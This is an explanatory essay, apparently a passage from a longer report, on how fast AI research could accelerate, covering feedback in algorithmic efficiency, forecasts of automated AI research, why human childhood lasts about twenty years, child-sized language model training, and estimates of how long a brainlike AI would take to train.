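The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported producing four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

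At 9 percent, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency leads to another 0.59 percent, then 0.34 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. On these numbers, the feedback more than doubles the effect of each discovery, but it fades without new ones.

The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high. It relies on people's own guesses about their productivity, which Anthropic also thinks are inflated. Those guesses were about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the gain and the score come from different models. They also cover only labour, while research needs chips as well. If labour makes up a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution is 1, four times as much labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6, which works out to 3 percent per point.

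The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, an estimate for pretraining. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

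Cunningham and colleagues expect the return on each point of capability to keep rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The recent value could be much higher than an average taken over more than a year. Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer, so their calculation is most useful as a list of what to measure.

They also describe how an acceleration might start and then stall. If two processes each use half the training computation and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law AI can at most halve the total. The easiest parts to hand over are probably those with quick, cheap tests, such as making existing code run faster. Some of these also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

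### Forecasts of automated research

Two forecasts from November 2026 show that well-informed people still disagree widely. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. He explained his change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, co-author of the study of data movement in large training runs, gave his forecast in a debate on Patel's podcast.

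| | Patel, November 13 | Erdil, November 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years | About a 20 percent chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that leads to AI better than any human expert |
| Longer term | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Full automation by 2040, as a median estimate |

The forecasts are about different events, so the gap between them is hard to state in years. An AI could match the best AI researchers without causing an intelligence explosion if training runs or a chip shortage held it back. But the forecasts' longer-term dates are ten years apart, which is too large a gap to come only from different definitions.

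Other forecasts vary. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. The survey came before most of the progress in coding agents, so both estimates would probably be higher now.

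Patel's main reason was the speed of recent progress in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that had been open for decades. This is strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, which many people had expected to remain a human strength, but weaker evidence about the pace of AI research. A computer can check a proof within hours at most, and a failed attempt wastes little. But a new way to train large models may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works, and better reasoning shortens that wait only if it lets the AI predict the result.

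## Why does a human take about twenty years to grow up?

Humans take longer to grow up than any other ape. Part of that time is spent growing a body, which an AI doesn't have to do, so only the time spent learning could be a guide to how long an AI needs to train. Biologists disagree about how much of childhood is needed for learning.

Growing a body does not have to take two decades. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, use a standard rule for how fast a mammal gains weight:

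growth per year = A·w^0.75,

where w is weight in kilograms and A is a growth constant. For most mammals A is about 1, and for primates it averages 0.4. For hunter-gatherer children between 5 and 10, it is only about 0.2. A five-year-old in these groups weighs 15.7 kg, and by this rule reaching 50 kg takes 2.67/A years. At the children's own rate that is about 13 years, which gives an adult-sized body at 18. At the usual primate rate it would take under seven years, and at the usual mammal rate under three. Real children speed up at puberty, so the sum is rough, but something other than the limits of mammalian growth is holding them back.

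### The energy a child's brain uses

The brain is one possible reason. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues combined brain scans to work out how much glucose, its main fuel, the brain uses from birth to adulthood. They compared this with the body's resting energy use and total daily energy needs.

| Brain's share of the body's energy | Males | Females |
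|---|---|---|
| Resting energy, at birth | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Resting energy, at the childhood peak | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy, at birth | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Total daily energy, at the childhood peak | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The adult brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's resting energy. The brain's glucose use peaks at about 5.2 years of age, at 167 grams a day for boys and 146 for girls. Children gain weight more slowly as this glucose use rises, and most slowly at about the age when it peaks. As it falls, they gain weight faster again until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the body has to slow its growth to fuel the brain.

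This match is between averages at different ages, and many other things change as children get older. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) looked for a trade-off by comparing individual children. In 42 children up to the age of 12, blood flow to the brain, a stand-in for its energy use, peaked at 5.6 years. Body mass index (weight relative to height) was lowest at 4.9 years, close to the age the theory predicts. But children with unusually high blood flow for their age were not thinner than others of the same age. This is a weak test because the sample was small and the researchers measured each child only once.

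The size of the childhood peak in brain energy use depends on the measure. According to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* (2024), the brain's rate of glucose use at three or four is twice the adult rate, but its oxygen use at six is only 25 percent above the young adult level.

The brain's demand for energy could explain why a five-year-old grows slowly, but not why a fifteen-year-old still hasn't grown up, since that demand has been falling for years by then. Learning also accounts for part of the energy use. Young brains build far more connections between nerve cells than they will keep, then remove many of them in response to experience, and the extra connections use a lot of energy.

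### Learning to find food

Kaplan and colleagues think childhood is long because people live on food that is hard to get. Chimpanzees mostly eat what they can pick, and they feed themselves from about age five. Human foragers hunt, dig up roots and extract nuts, which takes skill. In the three hunter-gatherer societies with good records (the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza), no children produced as much food as they ate until their mid to late teens. By 15 they had eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but produced less than 5 percent of what they would produce in a lifetime.

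Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical model gives a rule for when growing up should end. Each further year of development makes an adult more productive but carries a risk of dying before having children. Natural selection should therefore favour stopping when

proportional gain in adult production from one more year = yearly risk of death.

At 15, a hunter-gatherer can expect to live another 39 years and a wild chimpanzee another 15. If the risk of dying were the same every year, it would be about 2.6 percent for the human and 6.7 percent for the chimpanzee. A human should therefore keep developing until the gain from another year falls to 2.6 percent, while a chimpanzee should stop when it falls to 6.7 percent. Even if both learned at the same speed, the human would have the longer childhood. On this theory, humans take twenty years to grow up because our ancestors benefited from developing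 for that long, which may be much longer than it takes to become competent.

The best data on skill come from *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020), which used about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites to estimate each hunter's skill from what he or she brought back. The average hunter's skill peaked at age 33, but had reached 89 percent of its peak by 18 and stayed at or above that level through 56. The average peak age ranged from about 24 at two sites to 45 at another. More than half of the records come from the Aché of Paraguay, and only 7 percent are for people under 20, so the estimates for young hunters are less certain.

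Children are also more productive than Kaplan and colleagues' data suggested. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) combined records for 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. On average, five-year-olds brought back about a fifth as much food as they would at age 20, and ten-year-olds about half. Children mastered fruit picking early, but their returns from hunting and digging tubers kept rising into adulthood. One six-year-old Hadza child reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day, several times what the child could eat.

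*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) is a simulation study of why menopause evolved. In the simulations, families run short of food in the parents' middle age, when they have the most children to feed, and the older children help fill the gap with food they collect. A half-grown child who gathers fruit for younger siblings is already useful, so a long childhood is less of a burden on the family than it looks. Hagen suggests that the learning theory may need changing to fit the simulation results.

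### Childhood as a time to explore

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has a different account of what the time is for. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) starts from the problem that any learner gains information by trying new things and rewards by sticking with what works, but finds it hard to do both at once. Computer scientists often handle this by letting a program search widely and almost at random at first, then gradually narrowing the search. A program that only makes small improvements can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

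Gopnik thinks that humans divide their lives in the same way. Adults feed and protect children, so children are free to play, test odd ideas and be wrong. A chicken hatches with elaborate but narrow abilities and matures quickly, which works well in a predictable environment. Humans have spread into very different environments and keep changing them, so they benefit from a longer search.

Experiments give this account mixed support. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (2023) cites several studies in which children and adolescents explored more than adults, but adds that the cause of the change is unclear. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) describes conflicting results among children; in some studies, older children explored more broadly than younger ones. Even if Gopnik is right about how children think,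 the account doesn't yet explain why exploring should take fifteen or twenty years instead of eight.

### Separating learning from growing

Older children know more than younger ones, but they are also taller and stronger, so a rise in skill with age fits every theory. Comparing children of the same age who have had different amounts of practice can help separate the causes. Researchers did this by paying Hadza foragers to dig tubers and shoot at targets. Children who had spent years away at boarding school did as well as those who had lived in the bush all their lives. Women and girls, who dig far more often, were no more efficient at digging than men and boys. These results are some evidence against the learning theory, although the tests left out the hardest skills, such as tracking large animals.

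Another way is to measure knowledge and strength directly. In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (2023), Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues tested young people's knowledge of local plants and animals, measured their height and grip strength, and went along on their foraging trips. Ten-year-olds collected 80 percent as much shellfish as the best age group, but their success rate with traps was only about 30 percent of the best age group's. That fits the idea that harder skills take longer to learn. But knowing more did not help individuals with either task, while being taller helped them collect shellfish.

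The evidence on trapping is thin because only 31 of 724 traps caught anything. The children also foraged in groups and told each other where to set traps, so one expert could help everyone. Studies of the Tsimane of Bolivia suggest the opposite of the trapping results. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017) reports that learning seemed to matter more than body size for Tsimane hunters, whose kill rates did not peak until age 39.

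Some biologists think learning has little to do with our long childhood. Across mammals, species that live longer also start breeding later, so growing up slowly might simply come with a long life. Fossils also complicate the brain-energy theory. *Dental evidence for extended growth in early Homo from Dmanisi* (2024) reports human-like delays in the teeth of a child who died at about 11 in what is now Georgia, at least 1.77 million years ago, when brains were much smaller than ours. If childhood began to lengthen that early, a large brain can't have been the original reason. This evidence comes from only one child, though, and Smithsonian Magazine's *These fossil teeth from an 11-year-old reveal clues to why humans developed an unusually long childhood* reports another researcher's view that diet or the age of weaning could explain the teeth.

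The theories are also compatible. A child whose body grows late needs less food while learning, so evolution may have favoured building the brain first and the body afterwards. No study has estimated how many of the twenty years are learning time, but the foraging data suggest that people have most of the skills they need to support themselves by their late teens, and many of those skills well before then.

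### The order of abilities, and whether teaching can change it

Abilities appear in roughly the same order everywhere. Most children walk and say their first words at around one, combine words at around two, and understand by four or five that other people can hold false beliefs. In foraging societies, children can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals by the end of late childhood. They learn to hunt big game and make tools with several parts last. The brain is close to its adult volume by about six, long before these last skills appear, so those skills must depend on changes within the brain, on experience or on the rest of the body.

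Some experiences have to come early because the brain has sensitive periods, stages when it is unusually open to a certain kind of learning. Babies born with dense cataracts, for example, often never see sharply unless surgeons remove the cataracts in the first months. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in orphanages to move to foster care or stay where they were. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81 and the others 73, and those who had moved before age two tended to gain the most. These results show when experience has to start, but not how much of it a child needs.

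Intensive teaching can help children learn some skills earlier, though often not much earlier. In 1929, Arnold Gesell and Helen Thompson spent six weeks training one of a pair of identical twins to climb stairs, starting when she was 46 weeks old. At 52 weeks she climbed them in 26 seconds. Her untrained sister took 45 seconds at 53 weeks, but only 10 seconds after two weeks of practice. One pair of twins proves little, but their results clearly illustrate how a skill can depend on physical maturity.

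Learning to read depends less on the body, and children can start at five or at seven. When Sebastian Suggate and colleagues compared New Zealand pupils who had started at each age, the late starters had caught up by about age 11. The schools differed in other ways, but starting two years earlier does not seem to have given a lasting advantage.

Older students can sometimes go much faster. In American summer programmes for exceptionally able teenagers, some finish a year's high-school course in three weeks. An ordinary course has perhaps 150 hours of lessons over 36 weeks, while three weeks of six-hour days provide 90 hours. Much of the length of schooling comes from spreading lessons thinly, since these students take a twelfth of the usual weeks but more than half of the usual teaching hours.

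### A child's experience in hours and words

Sleep takes up most of a newborn's day and eight or nine hours of a teenager's. If a young person is awake for 14 hours a day on average, twenty years contain about 100,000 waking hours. Twelve years of school, at about 1,000 hours a year, account for only 12,000 of them.

The number of words is less certain. In a 1995 American study, Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 families and found that their toddlers heard between about 600 and 2,150 words an hour, depending on social class. At 14 hours a day, that is 3 to 11 million words a year, or 60 to 220 million by the age of 20. Later researchers have disputed the gap between classes, and nobody knows whether the rate for toddlers holds for teenagers. Someone who also reads for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 250 words a minute, gets through another 66 million words by 20.

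Developers typically train language models on trillions of words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 27 trillion words.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Twenty-year-old, low estimate | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot, high estimate | 290 million |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion |

The model received roughly 90,000 to 450,000 times as many words as the person.

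### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly contest to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, one track allows fewer than 100 million words and a harder one fewer than 10 million. Many of the tests are about grammar, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here".

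The winners of the first contest outscored some models trained on trillions of words on its tests. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by giving the model easy text first and harder text later, but this mostly failed. Changing the model's design and training task did work. In 2024, the best entry learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

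The 2024 results also showed that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. Teams could train a model on the same text many times, so they could use a lot of computation even with little text. In 2025 the organisers limited training in the main tracks to ten passes over the text, or a billion words in total for the larger track. New model designs and training tasks again did best. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese.

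These results are good evidence that a machine can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but weaker evidence about a twelve-year-old's other abilities, such as following a long argument or planning a day. Also, only 39 percent of the first contest's data resembled what children hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

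### What the word count leaves out

Counting only words makes children look like more efficient learners than they are, because they also learn from what they see and do. A human retina sends out about 10 million bits per second, according to a 2006 estimate. Over 100,000 waking hours, two eyes would produce roughly 900 trillion bytes, about six times as much data as the text used to train Qwen3. Most of it is repetition, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children can learn to talk well without sight, as those born blind do. But sighted children use what they see to learn about objects and people, which a language model has to work out from descriptions.

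Children can also run their own tests. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it and find out, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. Choosing the next test can greatly reduce the data needed, as in the search for a learning-rate threshold, where ten well-chosen tests replaced 1,023.

Evolution gives children a further advantage. A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection among nervous systems, and a count of words does not include that. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. That is too little to hold much detailed knowledge of the world, but plenty for a good learning method and some useful expectations about faces, voices and objects. Language models also inherit designs and settings that researchers found by training thousands of earlier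 models, and the count for Qwen3 leaves those out too.

In other ways the comparison is unfair to the machine. Qwen3 can work in more than a hundred languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, a range no twenty-year-old could match. Much of its training text is needed for that breadth, and a model that only had to know what one young adult knows would presumably need far less. BabyLM comes closest to testing this, but a proper comparison would have to cover a young adult's knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar.

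## Would an AI that learns like a child take years to train?

The length of human childhood suggests an argument that a humanlike AI would take a very long time to develop:

1. A machine with a humanlike mind has to learn most of what it knows from experience, as a child does.
2. A person needs about twenty years of experience to become a capable adult.
3. Researchers can't judge a design until a machine with that design has had all of this experience.
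4. The first design will have faults, and each redesign costs another twenty years.

If each machine needed twenty years to learn and the fifth design were the first good one, the work would take a century. Faster chips wouldn't help, because each machine would still have to learn in real time.

Language models don't take years to learn from text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 14 hours a day would need about 350,000 years to get through Qwen3's training text, but developers finish such training runs in months because their chips process many passages at once. It is more plausible that training would take years for a machine that has to learn by acting, seeing what happens and listening to a teacher.

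### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950), a founder of computer science, proposed saving time by educating a machine like a child. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program that could learn, which he called a child machine, and then teach it.

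Turing expected to need several attempts. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another design. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, but he hoped it would be faster because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. Mutations are also random, while an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

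Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but he didn't estimate how long each attempt would take. He also thought that computers were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. If a machine could use all of that extra speed to learn faster, twenty years of education would take about a week. But a human teacher can't teach a thousand times faster, so in Turing's version the length of the education would probably depend more on the teacher's speed than on the machine's.

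Some later researchers took up his proposal. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, to start out knowing little and learn from its teachers. Concerned mainly with safety, they argue that a babylike system would be too weak to do much harm or to hide its abilities, so researchers could study and improve it before letting it develop further. On this plan, researchers learn something at every stage without waiting for the machine to grow up.

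It is less clear how much researchers can learn about a design by testing an immature machine. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) distinguishes between realized intelligence, which is what a system can do now, and potential intelligence, which is the most it could achieve in its lifetime. Researchers can test realized intelligence at any time, but they want to know the system's potential. A newly hatched chick can do far more than a newborn baby, so comparing the two at that age would wrongly favor the chicken's design.

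*Raising AI* also describes nine ways for a tutor to speed up learning, such as splitting a task into parts, starting with easy versions and concentrating on situations the pupil handles badly. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett tried seven of them on small computer tasks, such as navigating a 15-by-15 grid. Each method cut the number of training steps on at least one task. They chose the tasks to show that tutoring can help, so the results don't show how much tutoring would shorten a more capable machine's education.

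### A human lifetime of computation

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, estimated how much computation a brain does while growing up. The estimate was part of a 2020 draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity:

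10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

She then raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because human technology is often less efficient than its natural counterpart. She gave this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5 percent in her forecast, according to a summary by Epoch AI. She gave most of the weight to estimates of 10^32 FLOP or more, which she based on how much data neural networks seemed to need.

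Cotra had two main objections to the lifetime estimate. First, many models already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime. Second, AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP. If ten times as much were enough for a world-changing AI, some rich company would probably have built one.

Companies have since trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. PaLM didn't transform the world, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022.

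It might be enough with better methods, which have improved much faster than Cotra expected. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, traces most of the error to algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, but it roughly tripled each year.

### A thirty-year upbringing in 140 days

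In 2021, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brainlike AI might work, defended the lifetime estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He made four assumptions for the sake of argument, without fully believing them:

- Human intelligence depends on a special learning algorithm.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from the ones in deep neural networks.
- People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
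- Researchers will eventually discover it and use it to build a world-changing AI.

On these assumptions, Cotra's objections are unpersuasive, because a brainlike algorithm should need about as little data as a brain does, and no company could have used an algorithm nobody had discovered.

Byrnes also rejects the thousandfold increase. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate a brain, so he thinks the increase counts the inefficiency of computers twice. He expects the requirement to be below 10^24 FLOP, because a program can do a calculation directly without simulating the neurons that do it in a brain. For example, a laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

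To estimate the calendar time, Byrnes starts from AlphaStar, which took 14 days to train. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days. In that time, the machine would go through 30 years of subjective experience, or about 80 seconds for every second of real time.

About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do 10^24 FLOP in a day. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates put the shortest efficient time for a language model training run of that size close to a day. Fitting thirty years of experience into one day would be a speed-up of about 11,000 times.

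These times assume that many chips can share the work, which may not be true of a brainlike algorithm. Byrnes considered a comparison by AI Impacts in which the best supercomputers of 2015 passed messages between their parts somewhat more slowly than a brain does. If message speed were the limiting factor, an artificial brain would run at roughly human speed, and thirty years of experience would take decades.

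Byrnes replies that the comparison treats almost every message as if it had to travel between chips, while most connections in a brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most messages would stay within one chip, and he calculates that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of what the comparison implies. He says he is no expert on parallel computing, and his two estimates of how densely the brain's fibres are packed differ by a factor of 17. But the margin is large enough that the simulation seems unlikely to be limited to real-time speed. It is harder to say whether the speed-up would be 80 or 11,000, since nobody has the algorithm.

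### Total time for several designs

If researchers train one design after another, then

total time = (years of experience per run × number of full runs) / speed-up.

| Experience per run | Full runs | Speed-up | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3 | None | 90 years |
| 30 years | 3 | 80 times | 14 months |
| 30 years | 10 | 80 times | 3.8 years |
| 15 years | 3 | 80 times | 7 months |
| 30 years | 1 | 80 times | 4.5 months |
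| 30 years | 3 | 10,000 times | 3 days |

The speed-up makes the largest difference, but researchers could also reduce the other two numbers. Byrnes thinks they might need only one or two full runs, along with many small studies. He believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. But GPT-3 was a larger version of a model OpenAI already understood. With a completely new algorithm, researchers wouldn't know which results from small studies carry over. Even experts on a familiar method can get this wrong, as Kaplan's mistake about model size shows.

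Researchers could also stop bad runs early. If they train three designs and drop two a fifth of the way through, the total falls from 90 years of experience to 42. At 80 times human speed, that takes about six months instead of 14. Early tests might miss runs that later fail, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, and they would probably be least useful for abilities that appear late, as skill at hunting big game does in people.

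Every child has to start from the beginning, but after one successful training run, a company can copy the model and give each copy a different job. It can also change part of the design while keeping most of what the model has learned, and Byrnes expects that researchers could often rescue a flawed run this way. A new learning algorithm might make the old parameters useless, but the old model could still teach the new one, as in distillation, much faster than a human could.

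A machine may also need less than thirty years of experience. Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they didn't spend all 15 years learning efficiently.

A designer might also choose to give a machine far more experience than a person gets. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate, made by applying the Chinchilla rule to brains, that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts it. Still, a small model with a great deal of experience can be cheaper than a large one with little, as long as the model can get through the experience quickly.

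Byrnes thinks it plausible, meaning more than about 25 percent likely, that training runs would add less than five years to the development of a brainlike AI. He guesses that the engineering would take about as long, three to six years. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, while people built the software, chips and expertise for large models, but a new algorithm could reuse much of this.

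### Learning from many lives at once

A child learns from only one life, but researchers can run many copies of a model at once. Suppose they make ten copies of a model that has learned as much as an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Can the researchers then combine what all ten copies learned into one model?

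Researchers routinely train many copies of a neural network at once and average their updates. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games, learned from many simultaneous games and mastered chess in four hours. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 updates, each using all the training pictures, whereas the usual method took 117,000 updates that each used fewer pictures. With enough chips, that could make training up to 39 times faster.

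A brainlike algorithm might not allow separate copies to merge what they learn, and Byrnes cautiously assumed for his main estimate that it wouldn't. A commenter objected that the brain's inability to merge experiences is weak evidence, because animals can't copy themselves and recombine, so evolution had no chance to favour brains that could merge experiences. Byrnes agreed that some merging would probably work, but thought that other learning has to happen in order. For example, a pupil needs to understand multiplication before powers.

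If a fifth of a 30-year upbringing has to happen in order and ten copies share the rest, the time needed falls to

30 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 8.4 years

before any speed-up. With unlimited copies it falls to six years.

If researchers can't merge experiences at all, the machine has to update on them one at a time. At Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's minimum of 3.6 milliseconds per update, a machine that updates once for every second of a 30-year upbringing needs at least 39 days. If it updates ten times per second of experience, it needs about 13 months. Merging experiences could therefore matter more than buying faster chips.

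### Learning in a simulated body

Robots have learned in simulation for years, which gives some evidence of how well accelerated experience works. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, ran thousands of simulated humanoids at once on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for video games. The robots learned to walk in 15 minutes. A child takes about a year, although much of that time goes on physical growth.

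Because a simulation never matches a real robot exactly, Seo and colleagues varied the simulated robots' weight, the friction of the ground and the delay before each movement, and regularly pushed the robots. A program that can walk under all these conditions is more likely to work on a real robot. The programs worked on real humanoid robots of two different models.

Developers still have to test the result on hardware, find where the simulation was wrong, correct it and train again. Seo and colleagues say fast training is valuable because of this cycle. If the hardware test and corrections take eight hours, cutting training from four hours to 15 minutes shortens the cycle from 12 hours to eight and a quarter. Even faster training could shorten it by at most another 15 minutes.

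Better simulations could reduce the number of these cycles. Each simulator has its own errors, and a program can learn to rely on them. *PolySim* (2025) trained a humanoid robot's control program in several simulators so that it wouldn't depend on the errors of any one. The program worked in a simulator it hadn't trained in, and then on a real robot without further training.

Tasks that combine walking with handling objects need a more detailed simulation. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used smartphone pictures to build digital copies of real scenes. People controlled a simulated humanoid through 45 demonstrations of three tasks, and software adapted these to new positions to produce 4,800 demonstrations. A model trained only on the simulated demonstrations completed the full task on a real robot 66.7 percent of the time, 20 percentage points more than a model trained on real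 demonstrations under matched conditions. Across five kinds of changed setting, success rose from 23 to 69 percent without any new real demonstrations.

However, producing the simulated demonstrations was only 1.8 times faster than collecting real ones. The software had to simulate every movement with realistic physics, and correct and repeat many failed attempts. At that rate, thirty years of experience would still take almost 17 years unless more computers shared the work. The simulation helped mostly by providing more varied practice, so a large speed-up in a simple task like walking may not carry over to harder ones.

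A model can also use simulated experience without any training. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot that had to touch a button. It took an average of 740 seconds without help, 371 seconds when it could read a record of the actions from a similar simulated task with a different button, and 348 seconds when it could read the files that defined the simulation. Each condition had only three trials, so the difference between 371 and 348 means little, but every trial with help was faster than the fastest one without.

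### Experience that takes real time

Byrnes expects a machine to learn almost everything from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. But simulations can't yet replace every kind of experience. He also considers a case he thinks very unlikely, in which a machine has to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking to people, and can't merge the experiences of several copies. Twenty thousand hours of this would take more than two years without a break, however fast the computer.

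Even a little practice in real time can take up most of the schedule. If r is the share of experience that has to happen in real time and s is the speed-up for the rest, an upbringing of Y years takes

Y × [r + (1 − r)/s].

This is Amdahl's law again. The table gives the time for one 30-year run.

| Share in real time | Rest 80 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | No time |
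| 1% | 8 months | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 22 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 15.2 years | 15 years |

If 5 percent of the experience has to happen in real time, the overall speed-up falls from 80 to 16, and training takes 22 months. The other 95 percent, still sped up 80 times, takes only about four of those months, so a better computer can save at most four months.

A company can speed up physical practice by using more robots, provided that it can combine what they learn. A hundred robots would collect 20,000 hours of practice in less than nine days. Robots break and need supervision, so this is much more expensive than running more simulations, but it doesn't have to take as long as a childhood.

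Conversation also takes real time, because people talk at the same speed however fast the machine runs. But a company can collect conversations from many people at once. If a thousand people each talk to a copy of the model for an hour a day, they provide about 42 years of nonstop conversation in a year. Models can also practise with other models that play the part of a person, but they may then learn those models' habits instead of people's.

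Tasks with slow results are harder to speed up. Suppose a machine advises companies on hiring, and it takes six months to find out whether a new employee was a good choice. The machine can advise on ten thousand hires at once, but the first results still take six months. If each round depends on the results of the one before, there can be only two rounds a year. An earlier signal, such as a manager's opinion after two weeks, could shorten the wait, but only if it predicted the later result well. Drug companies have the same problem with laboratory tests.

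### Whether a lack of data would stop fast progress

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers whether such limits would stop AI from quickly learning most human jobs. He accepts that today's learning methods might need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. But he expects AI researchers inside a data centre to discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job could then wear cameras and record their screens while they worked, producing about 300 years of experience of that job in four months.

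This algorithm would come from research on digital tasks, so Davidson needs to show that it would also work on physical and social ones. He points out that learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm could master either game. Researchers designed the Transformer for text and later found that it worked for images, sound and robot control. People also learn physics with brains that evolved for foraging.

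These examples are good evidence that a new algorithm would be useful outside the data centre, but weaker evidence that it would need as little data there as a human does, since the Transformer also works on many kinds of data but needs a lot of each.

Davidson expects two shortages of data to slow AI research. Models know today's methods well because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them, but there would be none for a method an AI had just invented. And once models are better than human experts, they can no longer improve by copying experts' work. He thinks both problems would make every step take longer, but each step could still be faster than the last. For example, two steps that would otherwise take four months and one month might take six months and six weeks. He would be surprised if the whole acceleration took more than twice as long.

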